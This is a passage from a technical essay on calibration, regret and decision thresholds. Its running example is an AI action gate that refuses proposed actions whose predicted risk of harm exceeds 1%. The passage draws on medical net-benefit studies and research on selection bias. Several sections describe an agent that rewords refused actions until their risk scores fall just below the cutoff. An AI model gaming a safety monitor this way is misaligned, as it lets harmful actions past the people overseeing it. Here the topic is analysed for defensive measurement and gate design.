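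These counts describe q, which can have a very different distribution from p. Random errors can produce values of q in ranges where there are no values of p. Suppose 1,000 actions all have p = 0.008 and the errors are uniform between −0.004 and 0.004. About 250 of the actions then have q between 0.009 and 0.011, although none has p in that range. Random errors also spread out values that are clustered together. If 100 actions have p within 0.0001 of the threshold and the errors are uniform between −0.002 and 0.002, only about 5 of them have q that close.

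A predictor that ignores some of the evidence can hide borderline cases completely. Suppose it reports 0.008 for every action in a group whose p ranges evenly from 0.005 to 0.011. It is calibrated, and none of the logged predictions are within 0.001 of the threshold. Yet a third of the actions have a p that close to the threshold, and the gate wrongly allows a sixth of the group.

Running a noisy predictor twice on the same actions gives a rough estimate of its noise. If the errors in the two runs are independent, the noise variance of a single run is half the variance of the difference between the two predictions. Errors shared by both runs cancel out of the difference, so this check can't detect them.

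If a predictor rounds to whole percentages, many actions may have q exactly equal to 0.01, and the gate's rule for ties then decides all of them. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) points out that the choice at a tie makes no difference when the prediction is correct but can matter when it may be wrong.

### Proposals chosen for their low predictions

The calculations so far assume that the predictor doesn't affect which actions people or agents propose. Suppose instead that an agent can see its scores and rewords each refused action until it passes. The agent has no reason to reword an action further once it passes, so predictions pile up just below 0.01. Normally, 25 of the day's 10,000 actions have q between 0.0095 and 0.01. If the agent pushes another 300 into that interval, the density there rises from 5 to 65. Comparing the counts just below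 and just above the cutoff can reveal such a pile. If the cutoff is lowered and the agent keeps rewording, the pile moves to just below the new cutoff.

The actions in the pile also tend to be riskier than predicted. This is Smith and Winkler's optimizer's curse, with the sign reversed because the agent looks for low predictions. Suppose K wordings of an action all have the same p, and the prediction errors are independent and normal with standard deviation s. The lowest of the K predictions understates p by κ·s on average, where κ is the expected maximum of K standard normal variables. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives κ as about 1.03 for K = 4 and 1.77 for K = 16.

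If p = 0.012 and s = 0.002, the lowest prediction from four wordings averages 0.0099, which is already below the cutoff. With sixteen wordings, it averages 0.0085.

If the wordings really differ in risk, some of the apparent improvement is real. Hu and Tang's formula for the average error is then (1 − h²)·σ·κ, where σ is the standard deviation of the predictions and h² is the fraction of their variance that comes from real differences. When real differences and noise contribute equally, the lowest of four predictions understates its p by about 0.73s. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) proves a more general limit of s√(2 ln K), which holds for any true values as long as large errors are about as rare as under a normal distribution.

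Passing a cutoff is a form of selection even without repeated attempts. Hu and Tang calculate that when a candidate passes despite a true value one standard deviation on the wrong side of the cutoff, its measured value is off by 1.53 standard deviations on average. For the action with p = 0.012, the predictions that pass the gate average about 0.009.

Without any such optimisation, the predictor can instead overstate the risk of actions just below the cutoff. If most proposed actions have a risk well below 1%, a noisy prediction of 0.009 will often be too high. A designer who measures errors on ordinary traffic might therefore conclude that the gate is cautious near its cutoff, and be wrong once agents adapt to it.

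Experiments on self-improving AI systems show how much choosing the best-scoring version can overstate its accuracy. Hu and Tang had language models rewrite their own instructions, four versions at a time, and adopt the best version if it beat the current one on a small set of test questions, which stayed the same in every round. By the end, accuracy on those questions exceeded accuracy on 600 separate questions by 13 to 20 percentage points when the test set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. Their model of this effect predicted the average overstatement well for versions adopted in the first round (9.0 points against an observed 9.1 with 16 questions) but was off by several points for individual tasks and language models.

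Stricter rules for adopting a new version didn't reliably help over whole runs. Testing the starting and final instructions on 64 questions not used in the selection removed the average bias in the reported gain, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* also uses fresh measurements and averages several runs for each candidate. Averaging four runs halves the noise, which in its experiments lowered the limit on the overstatement from 0.05–0.06 to 0.025–0.030 on a 0-to-1 score. For a gate, the equivalent would be to rescore allowed actions with a separate predictor whose scores the agent never sees. That removes the curse only to the extent that the two predictors make different errors.

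### Calibration lost through selection

Selection can also make predictions less reliable when nobody is trying to pass a check. Somani, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Funnel*, found this in a large search-advertising system. A model predicts the probability that an ad is relevant to a search. Filters then remove some ads, and the rest enter an auction that uses the same predictions to apply quality thresholds and rank the ads.

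Expected calibration error is the average gap between the predictions and the event frequency among the cases that received them. In two regions, it was 1.56 and 1.85 percentage points at the model's output and 7.84 and 8.09 points after filtering, although the model and its predictions had not changed. Among the ads with the highest scores, the share that was relevant was 6 to 24 points lower than predicted.

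This happened because the filters used information the model's score didn't reflect. Selecting on the score alone preserves calibration, because it keeps or drops cases with the same score regardless of their outcomes. Selecting on anything else that helps predict the outcome can break calibration. For example, suppose the gate's predictor gives q = 0.008 to 1,000 possible actions, and 8 of them would do harm, so it is calibrated. An agent proposes only the 250 that best serve its task, and 6 of these (2.4%) would do harm. The gate should refuse all 250, but it allows them because each still has a prediction of 0.008.

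Somani and colleagues separated the average error after filtering into three parts: error already present in the model, a change in the mix of scores, and a change in outcomes among ads with similar scores. In one region, the change in outcomes contributed 7.5 points, which the other two parts together reduced to a total of 7.3. In the other region, it contributed 7.0 of the 7.8 points. Recalibrating the model on its original inputs could not have corrected this part of the error.

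Instead they refitted the link between scores and relevance using about 500,000 labelled ads that had survived the filters. In a 20-day randomised test in two regions, this cut the calibration error by 60% and 71% before the auction, and by 63% and 80% among the ads that users saw. The system also showed ads 3.1% and 9.2% less often, mainly because irrelevant ads no longer passed the quality thresholds. The click rate rose by 1% and 2%, with no significant change in revenue.

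The direction of the error is hard to predict. In a simulation on public advertising data, when a selector with extra information kept the 10% of cases it ranked highest, the event was 6.8 points more common than the scores implied, and when it kept the lowest 10%, the event was 7.7 points less common. The shifts were below one point when the selector and the predictor had the same information.

Refitting would be harder for a gate. Somani and colleagues had relevance labels for every stage, including for ads that users never saw, whereas a gate usually yields no data on the outcomes of the actions it blocks. Harm is also rare, and measuring a frequency near 1% with a standard error of 0.001 takes about 10,000 labelled actions with similar predictions. If only 50 actions a day fall in that range, collecting them takes 200 days. The refit also changes which cases pass, so Somani and colleagues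 advise repeating it regularly. An agent that adapts to each new version of the gate could make the labels out of date before there are enough of them.

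## Choosing a measure of prediction error that bounds decision loss

Developers often publish an error figure with a predictor, such as an expected calibration error of one percentage point. Someone planning to run a gate on the predictions needs to know whether that figure bounds the loss from treating q as if it were p. Only some error measures give such a bound, and some of those can't be estimated from any finite sample.

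Calibration measures also cover only one part of the regret. Let f(q) be the frequency of the event among all cases with prediction q. A user who knew f could replace each q with f(q) before comparing it with the threshold, so

regret = the loss that this remapping would remove + the loss that would remain.

The second part arises when cases with different p get the same prediction, which can happen even when the predictor is perfectly calibrated. All the measures below concern the first part. A good score on them means users can take the predictions at face value, but the predictions may still be uninformative.

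### The two guarantees of perfect calibration

A calibrated predictor gives two guarantees to anyone who picks the action with the lowest expected loss according to q. Gopalan and colleagues call them "no surprises" and "no regrets". No surprises means the average loss equals the average the predictions imply. No regrets means no other rule for choosing actions from q has a lower expected loss.

The table applies the gate's losses, 1 for a needless refusal and 99 for an allowed harm, to four groups of 1,000 actions.

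| Group | q | Harmful actions | Gate's decision | Loss implied by q | Actual loss | Loss from the opposite decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.004 | 4 | Allow | 396 | 396 | 996 |
| B | 0.020 | 20 | Refuse | 980 | 980 | 1,980 |
| C | 0.004 | 8 | Allow | 396 | 792 | 992 |
| D | 0.008 | 12 | Allow | 792 | 1,188 | 988 |

In groups A and B, the predictions are calibrated and both guarantees hold. In group C, harm is twice as common as predicted, so the loss is higher than predicted, but allowing the actions still loses less than refusing them. In group D, the loss is also higher than predicted, and the decision is wrong because refusing would have lost 200 fewer units. Errors in the predicted loss matter mainly to someone who budgets for losses or uses the predictions to decide whether to run the system at all.

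### Expected calibration error and calibration decision loss

Expected calibration error, the average of |f(q) − q|, is 0.004 for both group C and group D, although only group D involves a wrong decision.

In an example from Hu and Wu's *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024), a forecaster predicts a 40% chance of rain on half of all days and 60% on the other half. It rains on 20% of the days in the first group and 80% in the second, so the expected calibration error is 0.2. Someone who takes an umbrella when the forecast is at least 50% loses nothing, because correcting the forecasts would not change any of their decisions. Someone with a threshold of 30% does lose, because they take an umbrella when the forecast is 40% but the real chance is only 20%.

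Hu and Wu therefore measure miscalibration by its effect on payoffs. For a given decision task, they compare the payoff from trusting q with the payoff after replacing each q with f(q). Calibration decision loss is the largest difference over all tasks with payoffs between 0 and 1, including tasks with many actions. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) connects this loss to swap regret, the most that a user could gain in hindsight by consistently replacing each predicted value with another. For any given task, the payoff difference equals the swap regret because f(q) is the best replacement for q.

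Calibration decision loss (CDL) and expected calibration error (ECE) constrain each other:

ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × ECE.

The upper bound holds because the worst tasks are threshold decisions (the V-shaped losses), where the regret is at most twice the gap between q and f(q). The lower bound comes from a user who reports a number x and receives 1 − (x − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. Miscalibration lowers this user's average payoff by the average squared gap, which is at least the square of the average gap.

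Gopalan and Hu show that both ends of the range are possible. Suppose a predictor always reports 0.50 for an event with a frequency of 0.51. A user who earns 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise may always guess that the event won't happen. That guess is right 49% of the time and the opposite guess 51%, so the user loses 0.02 on average. Now suppose the predictions are evenly spread from 0.01 to 1 and each is 0.01 too high. Few predictions are close enough to any given threshold for the error to change the decision, so the calibration decision loss is only about 0.0001. The expected calibration error is 0.01 in both cases, but the possible loss is about 200 times larger in the first.

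At the gate, the regret of a flip is at most (a + b) times the distortion, and the same limit applies to miscalibration with f(q) in place of p. The average loss from miscalibration is therefore at most

(a + b) × ECE.

With an expected calibration error of 0.01, the bound on loss is 1 unit per action, which is no better than the loss from refusing everything. An error of one percentage point therefore gives no useful guarantee on its own when the threshold is 1%.

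### A tiny shift at the threshold

Smooth calibration error is less sensitive than expected calibration error to small changes in the predictions. It is the largest average of w(q) × (y − q) over all cases that any weight function w can produce if its values and slope both stay between −1 and 1. Without the limit on slope, this maximum would equal the expected calibration error, because w could be +1 wherever f(q) is above q and −1 wherever it is below.

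The limit on slope matters when a small change in q reverses a decision. Suppose 500 actions have p = 0.008 and another 500 have p = 0.012. A predictor that outputs 0.01 for all of them is calibrated. The gate allows all 1,000, and its regret is 100 units because both kinds have the same predicted probability.

If each prediction shifts by one millionth in the wrong direction, to 0.010001 for the safer actions and 0.009999 for the riskier ones, the gate refuses the safer actions and allows the riskier ones, which doubles the regret to 200 units. A user who knew f could now avoid all of this regret. The expected calibration error rises from 0 to 0.002, and (a + b) × ECE equals the observed loss of 0.2 units per action. The smooth calibration error is only about two billionths, because w can barely change between two predictions this close.

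*Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar example with a threshold of 0.75, adapted from earlier work that treated the sudden jump as a defect of expected calibration error. The jump is a defect for a developer who wants two almost identical models to have almost identical scores, but it is useful to someone who decides by a threshold and needs to know that one of the models leads to much worse decisions.

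Smooth calibration is still useful for decisions that change gradually with q. Gopalan and colleagues prove that if the losses and the allowed remappings vary smoothly, smooth calibration error bounds the gain from remapping. Users can also get a weaker guarantee by adding noise to the predictions before acting.

Developers usually calculate expected calibration error by sorting predictions into equal-width buckets, which can hide or exaggerate errors. Gopalan and Hu describe a predictor whose predictions are all very close to one half. Its bucketed error is zero with an odd number of buckets and almost one half with an even number. A more ordinary problem arises when the decision threshold is low. With ten buckets, all predictions below 10% fall into the same bucket, so errors from 5% predictions that are too high can cancel errors from 1% predictions that are too low.

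### Checking ranges of predictions or known decisions

Rossellini and colleagues introduced cutoff calibration error, which Gopalan and colleagues call interval-restricted calibration error. For each interval of q, it sums y − q over the cases in that interval, divides by the total number of cases, and takes the absolute value. The error is the largest of these values. In the shifted example, the interval containing only the riskier actions gives 0.5 × 0.002 = 0.001, so the measure detects the problem.

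Decision calibration is useful when the tasks are known in advance. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2025, revised 2026) credits the idea to Zhao and colleagues (2021). A forecast is decision-calibrated for a task if the average loss it predicts for the chosen actions equals their actual average loss. At the gate, it is enough to check that the average predicted probability of harm matches the frequency of harm among allowed actions, and separately among refused ones.

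This check detects surprises but not regrets. Suppose the gate allows 1,000 actions with q = 0.008, of which 12 do harm, and another 1,000 with q = 0.005, of which 1 does harm. The predictions imply 13 harms in total and 13 occur, so the check passes, but refusing the first 1,000 actions would have saved 200 units.

*Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses* closes this gap with a second check. The 2025 paper also requires accurate loss predictions for the actions that a set of alternative rules would have chosen. The argument has three steps:

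1. The chosen actions have the lowest predicted loss.
2. The predicted losses are accurate for both the chosen actions and the alternatives.
3. The chosen actions therefore do at least as well as the alternatives in reality, apart from any error in the checks.

### Why some measures cannot be estimated

A measure is useful only if someone can calculate it from a limited number of predictions and outcomes. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that calibration decision loss can't be calculated this way. Suppose predictions are evenly spread between 1/3 and 2/3 and perfectly calibrated. In any sample, all the predictions are different, so a remapping can replace each one with the outcome that followed it. For a user with a squared-error payoff, this remapping appears to improve the average payoff by at least 1/9, however large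 the sample is, even though the true gain is zero.

Gopalan and colleagues conclude that no measure can both limit the loss of every user who acts directly on the predicted probability q and approach zero on large samples from a calibrated predictor. A single outcome reveals little about a probability, so an evaluator needs several cases with the same prediction. They use this to prove a lower bound on the sample size. If a predictor can report a million different values with equal probability, a sample of a few hundred cases will probably contain no repeats. Without repeats, the evaluator cannot tell whether each value is an accurate probability or always leads to the same outcome.

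Rounding the predictor's output avoids this problem, because a predictor that reports only a few values repeats them often. Rossellini and colleagues prove that a training method must usually produce a predictor with a limited number of distinct outputs if it is to guarantee a low expected calibration error on every possible source of data. Standard methods such as logistic regression give a continuous range of values, so they cannot offer this guarantee.

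### Limiting the remappings

Another solution is to compare the user's decisions with a smaller set of alternatives. Rossellini and colleagues allow only monotone remappings, which never turn a higher prediction into a lower one. They argue that nobody would carry an umbrella only when the forecast chance of rain was between 20% and 50%. For a user with a single threshold, a monotone remapping just changes the cutoff for q. If the two costs add up to 1, the best alternative cutoff can reduce the user's loss by at most twice the cutoff calibration error.

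Gopalan and colleagues prove a partial converse: if no user can gain more than ε from monotone remapping, the cutoff calibration error is at most of order √ε. They also show how to estimate the possible gain from monotone remapping to within ε using about 1/ε² cases, ignoring logarithmic factors. Their method also works when users may act in up to r separate ranges of q, but the number of cases needed grows in proportion to r.

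Gopalan and colleagues prove that no finite sample is enough to handle smooth remappings. Even with a limited slope, a smooth function can wiggle slightly above and below the threshold, reversing the decision each time. With enough wiggles, it can produce any pattern of decisions on any finite set of predictions.

Bairaktari and colleagues object that monotone remappings miss some kinds of miscalibration, such as overconfidence. Overconfidence alone is a weak example, because the event usually still becomes more frequent as the predicted probability q rises, so a monotone remapping can correct it. The objection is stronger when an agent rewords its actions until q falls below the cutoff of 0.01. Actions just below the cutoff may then be riskier than those just above it. A user who knew this would refuse the actions just below 0.01 and allow those just above it, which no single cutoff can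 do.

The guarantees also require a great deal of data at low thresholds. With n labelled cases, Rossellini and colleagues' estimate of the cutoff calibration error is within about 22/√n of the true value with 95% confidence, or 0.022 for a million cases. The gate's loss can be up to 200 times the cutoff calibration error, so this uncertainty alone adds more than 4 units per action to the bound on the loss. Their 22/√n bound covers every possible distribution, and the typical error will be much smaller, but someone who needs the formal guarantee can't rely on the typical error.

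### Recalibrating the predictions

Isotonic regression finds the monotone remapping that best fits a set of labelled cases. The usual algorithm, Pool Adjacent Violators, starts with the observed frequency at each prediction. It merges two neighbouring groups whenever the one with the higher prediction has a lower or equal frequency, and assigns the merged group their combined frequency.

For example, suppose 1,000 labelled actions received each of the predictions 0.004, 0.006, 0.008 and 0.012, and that 3, 14, 10 and 15 actions in the respective groups caused harm. The frequency of harm falls from 0.014 in the second group to 0.010 in the third, so the algorithm merges these groups and assigns both a probability of 24/2,000 = 0.012. The gate now refuses actions originally scored at 0.006 and 0.008, which saves 400 units on these data.

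Gopalan and colleagues prove that, for every bounded proper loss, this remapping does at least as well on the labelled data as any other monotone remapping. With about 1/ε² labelled cases, again ignoring logarithms, its expected loss on new cases is within ε of the best monotone remapping's. Users with different thresholds can therefore share one recalibrated predictor. The proof uses the fact that moving a prediction towards the true frequency never increases a proper loss on average. If two neighbouring groups have frequencies in the wrong order, a monotone remapping does at least as well by giving them the same prediction as by giving them different ones.

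Uniform-mass binning instead divides the predictions into groups with equal numbers of predictions and replaces each prediction with the outcome's frequency in its group. Gopalan and colleagues prove that, with enough groups, it does nearly as well as remappings that cross each threshold only a few times. It can therefore correct some errors that monotone remapping can't. At the gate, 100 groups would each contain 1% of the actions. Each group near the threshold, where the density is 5 per unit of probability, would cover a range of about 0.002.

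Platt scaling fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the outcomes. It needs less data when the curve has the right shape, but Rossellini and colleagues give an example in which the predictions remain miscalibrated even with unlimited data. None of these methods can recover information that the predictor left out.

### Rounding before acting

Bairaktari and colleagues keep all the possible remappings but change the assumption about how the user acts. Their measure, soft-binned calibration decision loss, applies to users who round q to a coarse grid before choosing an action. These users round a prediction between two grid points up or down at random, with probabilities that leave the average unchanged. The measure is roughly the calibration decision loss of the rounded predictions, ignoring gaps smaller than the grid spacing. Its definition uses a grid whose spacing is about equal to the measured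 loss.

If the measure is at most α, then in any task with payoffs between 0 and 1, a user who rounds predictions to the matching grid could gain at most 4α by systematically swapping one action for another. The error in estimating the measure from n samples shrinks at a rate of about 1/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors, and provably no measure with such a guarantee can do substantially better.

The table summarises how the measures compare.

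| Measure | Decisions with a guarantee | Estimation error with n cases |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error and calibration decision loss | Any decision based directly on q | Need not shrink |
| Smooth calibration error | Decisions that vary smoothly with q | About 1/√n |
| Cutoff calibration error | Direct use of q, compared with monotone remappings | About 1/√n |
| Binned expected calibration error | Any decision after rounding | About 1/n^(1/3) |
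| Soft-binned calibration decision loss | Any decision after rounding | About 1/√n, apart from logarithms |

In their simulations, the soft-binned measure varied least between samples in most settings. It also still tracked the possible gain from remapping when the best remapping was not monotone, whereas cutoff calibration error did not. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proposes another measure, rankECE, and argues that it can be estimated from finite samples while still giving guarantees for decisions.

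The new guarantee is still too coarse for the gate. With α = 0.01, the matching grid has a spacing of 1/128, or about 0.0078. A prediction of 0.009 becomes 0.0078 in 85% of cases and 0.0156 in 15%, so the gate would refuse 15% of identical actions at random. The guarantee also allows a loss of up to 4α on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about 4 units per action at the gate, or four times the loss from refusing every action.

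### When similar forecasts lead to different costs

Raeth and Ludwig tested whether standard forecast scores identify the better model for practical decisions. They compared IFS ENS, the conventional ensemble forecast from the European weather centre ECMWF, with the machine-learning model ArchesWeatherGen. Each model supplied 50 parallel forecasts for 2021, up to 15 days ahead. The main standard score was the continuous ranked probability score, which compares the whole forecast distribution with the observed value.

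In the frost task, a farmer decides whether to protect crops that die below a set temperature, which ranges from −4 °C to 4 °C. The two models had similar standard scores for temperature, especially 15 days ahead. But at that lead time, ArchesWeatherGen led to costs up to 15% lower than the other model for hardy crops and up to 11% higher for sensitive ones.

The heat task was to decide whether to protect people from temperatures above a threshold, set between 30 °C and 38 °C. The models' standard scores were again similar, but ten days ahead, ArchesWeatherGen reduced costs by up to 9% at the high thresholds. Which model was better also varied by region, with ArchesWeatherGen doing better in the Mediterranean than in central Europe.

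In the third task, the operator of an offshore wind farm had eleven options. It could promise an amount of power or switch the turbines off, and it paid a penalty for any shortfall. The differences in cost were small. Raeth and Ludwig suggest that this task depends on the whole range of wind speeds, as the standard score does, whereas the frost and heat tasks depend on a narrow range of temperatures.

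They also report a "cost gap" between predicted and actual costs, which was up to 19% smaller with ArchesWeatherGen for some frost thresholds and up to 15% larger for others. This gap is harder to interpret because they took its absolute value for each forecast before averaging, so even a calibrated forecast has one. For example, an allowed action with p = 0.004 has an expected cost of 0.396 units, but its actual cost is always 0 or 99. The differences in actual cost are therefore better evidence.

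The study has other limits. Raeth and Ludwig invented the cost functions to represent plausible users, and the percentages above are the largest differences across many settings. They also judged each model against a different reconstruction of the weather, which could account for part of the difference between them. Still, which model was better depended on the threshold, even within a single task, so an overall score would be a poor way for a farmer to choose between them.

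### Which measure to use

With a known threshold, the most direct test is to calculate how much another cutoff would have saved. Lowering the cutoff from t to c refuses the actions with q between them, and the saving is

(a + b) × (number of harms − t × number of actions).

Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 labelled actions have q between 0.008 and 0.01, and 13 of them did harm. Lowering the gate's cutoff to 0.008 would have reduced the loss by 100 × (13 − 10) = 300 units. But the count of 13 has a standard error of about 3.6, which corresponds to 360 units, so the apparent reduction could easily be due to chance. With ten times as many cases and the same frequency of harm, the excess would be 30 harms with a standard error of about 11, which is much stronger evidence. The best of many cutoffs tends to look better than it is (the optimizer's curse), so an evaluator who tries many should check the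 best one on new data. Testing higher cutoffs requires the outcomes of some actions that the gate would normally refuse.

If the threshold is undecided, the evaluator can repeat this calculation across the plausible range, such as 0.005 to 0.02, and report the largest saving. Isotonic regression suits this case because a single remapping works for every threshold. Cutoff calibration error is a useful check when the range is wide, but at a 1% threshold it is not very informative unless its value is far below 0.01.

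A predictor with many users needs a measure that covers tasks its developer can't foresee. Cutoff calibration error is suitable if users will apply simple cutoffs. If they may have more complicated tasks and are willing to round, the developer can publish the soft-binned measure along with the grid it requires. With either measure, the developer should state the payoff scale it assumes, so that a user whose worst loss is 99 units can multiply by 99.

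Users may also apply the predictor to different kinds of cases. Gopalan and Hu note that a medical predictor can be calibrated across all patients but not for those with a particular medical history. Multicalibration requires calibration within each of a chosen set of groups. For a gate, the groups might be file deletions, payments and outgoing messages, each with enough labelled outcomes to check separately. A predictor calibrated within every group can still influence decisions, depending on which cases within a group it gives the same prediction.

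## Estimating the value lost and the value of better predictions

The bounds on regret give the largest loss that an error of a given size could cause. With enough cases whose outcomes are known, a designer can instead estimate how much a predictor reduces losses and how much further a better one would reduce them. Most of the methods for this come from medicine, where p is a long-run frequency, the share of patients with the same recorded characteristics who have the event.

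### Net benefit and decision curves

Vickers and Elkin introduced net benefit in 2006. It measures how much a decision rule gains compared with never acting:

net benefit = (true positives − false positives × t/(1 − t)) / number of cases.

A true positive is a treated patient who has the event, and a false positive is a treated patient who doesn't. The weight t/(1 − t) is the odds at the threshold, which equals the cost ratio a/b. At a threshold of 2%, one true positive is worth 49 false positives.

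Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues (2024), in *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation*, give counts that are easy to work through by hand. They took 500 patients from GUSTO-I, a large trial of clot-dissolving drugs, and used a model to predict each patient's risk of dying within 30 days of a heart attack. Of the 43 patients who died, 41 had a predicted risk of at least 2%. So did 310 of the 457 survivors. If doctors gave more aggressive treatment at a threshold of 2%, the net benefit of each policy would be:

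- Follow the model: (41 − 310/49)/500 = 0.0693
- Treat everyone: (43 − 457/49)/500 = 0.0673
- Treat no one: 0

Following the model leaves two of the patients who died untreated, but it spares 147 survivors the treatment, which is worth three true positives. The net gain over treating everyone is one true positive per 500 patients, or 0.002 per patient. This is equivalent to 98 fewer unnecessary treatments per 1,000 patients.

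Refusing an action at the gate corresponds to treating a patient. Net benefit multiplied by 99 gives the units saved per action compared with allowing everything, so a fall in net benefit multiplied by 99 is the average regret per action. A regret of 5 units a day across 10,000 actions lowers net benefit by about 0.000005, so the size of the loss is hard to judge without also multiplying by the number of decisions. To estimate the missing outcomes of refused actions, a designer could run a random sample of those actions in an isolated copy of the system.

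A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold t, usually with separate lines for following the model, treating everyone and treating no one. If the event rate is r, treating everyone has a net benefit of (r − t)/(1 − t). This is positive when the threshold is below the event rate and negative when it is above.

The weight is right only if t reflects how harmful each kind of error really is. *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* (Rapsomaniki, White and colleagues, 2011) describes a treatment so cheap and effective that even low-risk patients should get it, although a guideline reserves it for patients at high risk. A model that overstates everyone's risk would then do more good than a calibrated one, because more people would get the treatment. If company policy sets a cutoff that doesn't match the harms of the gate's errors, the designer should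 apply that cutoff to q but keep the weight at 1/99.

### When a model is worse than no model

In decision curve analysis, a model does harm if its net benefit is lower than that of treating everyone or treating no one. Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of risk prediction models*, simulated 500,000 cases in each of many settings to find out when this happens. Event rates were 1%, 20% or 70%, and the AUC ranged from 0.57 to 0.998. They calculated each case's true risk and distorted it on the log-odds scale, either by adding a constant or by stretching or compressing the range. Neither change affects the model's ranking of the cases.

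| Distortion | Effect on predictions | Thresholds at which the model could do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Overestimation | All too high | Some above the event rate |
| Underestimation | All too low | Some below the event rate |
| Overfitting | Too extreme | Some on both sides |
| Underfitting | Too close to the event rate | None |

All four distortions lowered net benefit. The loss was smaller when the model ranked cases well and when the threshold was close to the event rate.

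A model is worse than treating no one if the event rate among the patients it selects for treatment is below the treatment threshold t. Overestimation causes this by adding low-risk patients to the treated group. A model is worse than treating everyone if the event rate among the patients it leaves untreated is above t, which underestimation causes by leaving out high-risk patients. Underfitting is safer because when an underfitted model departs from the better default for a patient, that patient's true risk is usually even further from the event rate than the prediction.

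This gives a quick check for a gate. Suppose it refuses 1,000 actions a day and only 8 of them would have done harm. That is below the 1% threshold, so switching the gate off would save 992 − 8 × 99 = 200 units a day. A predictor that only ever understates risk can't fail this check, since every action it refuses has a p above the threshold. It can still fail the other check if more than 1% of the actions it allows do harm, in which case refusing everything would lose less value.

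Van Calster and Vickers also tested a real model for men who had received chemotherapy for testicular cancer that had spread. Surgeons often remove the remaining lymph nodes, but removing benign tissue doesn't help the patient. The model, built with data on 150 patients in Norway, used five characteristics to predict the probability that the tissue was benign. Among 315 patients in Indiana, its AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.77 and its predictions were too extreme. Only 27% of the Indiana patients had benign tissue, compared with 52% in Norway.

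The model did harm at thresholds up to 0.15, where acting as if all the patients had benign tissue was better, and from 0.65 to 0.90, where acting as if none of them had it was better. The upper range probably matters more, because missing a cancer is worse than an unnecessary operation, so a surgeon would want a high probability of benign tissue before not operating. Recalibrating the model removed the harm at all thresholds, but Van Calster and Vickers used the Indiana patients both to recalibrate it and to test the result, which probably overstated the recalibrated model's performance.

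They found the same pattern in published studies. A version of the Framingham score for heart disease overestimated risk in British patients. Within ten years, 6.6% of the women and 8.7% of the men developed the disease. Using the score did harm at thresholds of about 20% and above. The British threshold for prescribing statins was 20% when Rapsomaniki and colleagues wrote.

Miscalibration can also distort comparisons between models. In the simulations, adding a useful predictor sometimes lowered net benefit because the larger model was miscalibrated. Developers can also easily overestimate a new predictor's value if they fit the new model to local data and compare it with an old model they haven't refitted, because the improvement may come only from better calibration.

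### Information that changes the decision

Net benefit measures the value of the current predictor. The value of information measures what someone would gain by learning more before choosing. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is

the expected payoff from choosing after the uncertainty is resolved − the expected payoff of the best choice now.

Suppose an action has p = 0.011, and a further check would change this to 0.006 or 0.016 with equal probability. Without the check, the gate should refuse. If the check gives 0.006, the gate should allow the action, which saves 100 × (0.01 − 0.006) = 0.4 units. This happens half the time, so the check is worth 0.2 units.

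Now suppose p = 0.017 and the check would change it to 0.012 or 0.022. The check is just as informative about the probability of harm, but the gate refuses in both cases, as it would have without the check, so the check is worth nothing. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (De Lara and Gossner, 2019) proves the general rule that information has positive value exactly when there is some chance that it will make a currently optimal action no longer optimal.

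### Estimating EVPI for a risk model

A model fitted to a limited sample differs from the one that unlimited data would produce. Sadatsafavi, Lee and Gustafson (2021), in *Uncertainty and the Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling*, estimate how much net benefit this difference costs:

1. Fit the model and record its prediction for each patient.
2. Draw a bootstrap sample, which is a random sample from the original data with replacement, and repeat the whole fitting procedure on it.
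3. Treat the refitted model's predictions as the correct probabilities. Use them in place of the outcomes to calculate the net benefit of following the original model, of treating everyone and of following the correct probabilities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and average each net benefit.
5. Take the average for the correct probabilities and subtract the best average available now, whether that comes from the original model, treating everyone or treating no one.

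Among 1,000 GUSTO-I patients, with a treatment threshold of 2%, the average net benefit was 0.0478 for treating everyone, 0.0484 for using the model and 0.0489 for using the correct probabilities. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the difference between the last two, 0.0005. Using the correct probabilities would have increased the model's gain over treating everyone by 87%. In 27% of the repetitions, the original model was not the best of the three policies available. With all 40,830 patients, the EVPI fell below 0.00001.

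If following the model is the best choice available, this EVPI is the expected regret from errors due to the limited sample, measured in true positives per patient. It leaves out errors from an unrepresentative sample or a missing predictor, because all the refitted models use the same patients and characteristics and so share those errors. Sadatsafavi and colleagues also advise caution with machine-learning models, because the method assumes that the model has roughly the right form.

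A hospital may only need to decide whether to use an existing model. Sadatsafavi, Lee and colleagues (2022) address this decision in *Value of Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models* by resampling a set of test patients without refitting the model. Each resample represents one possible version of the true population. The table shows three of their 10,000 resamples for a test set of 500 patients.

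| Draw | Net benefit of the model | Net benefit of treating everyone | Gain from knowing which is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0830 | 0.0801 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.0936 | 0.1010 | 0.0074 |
| 3 | 0.0787 | 0.0784 | 0 |
| Average of all draws | 0.0694 | 0.0674 | 0.0005 |

The model is the better choice on average, so knowing the better choice in advance gains nothing in draws where the model is better. Treating everyone was better in 24% of the draws, and the average gain from knowing this in advance was 0.0005. Across the roughly 800,000 heart attacks in the United States each year, that gain is equivalent to 400 more true positives, or 19,600 fewer false positives.

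The 95% confidence interval for the model's advantage ran from −0.0050 to 0.0055, so a conventional test would be inconclusive. Under decision theory, the hospital should still use the model for now because its expected net benefit is higher, and it should decide separately whether more data is worth collecting. That reasoning is weaker if adopting a model and later abandoning it is expensive.

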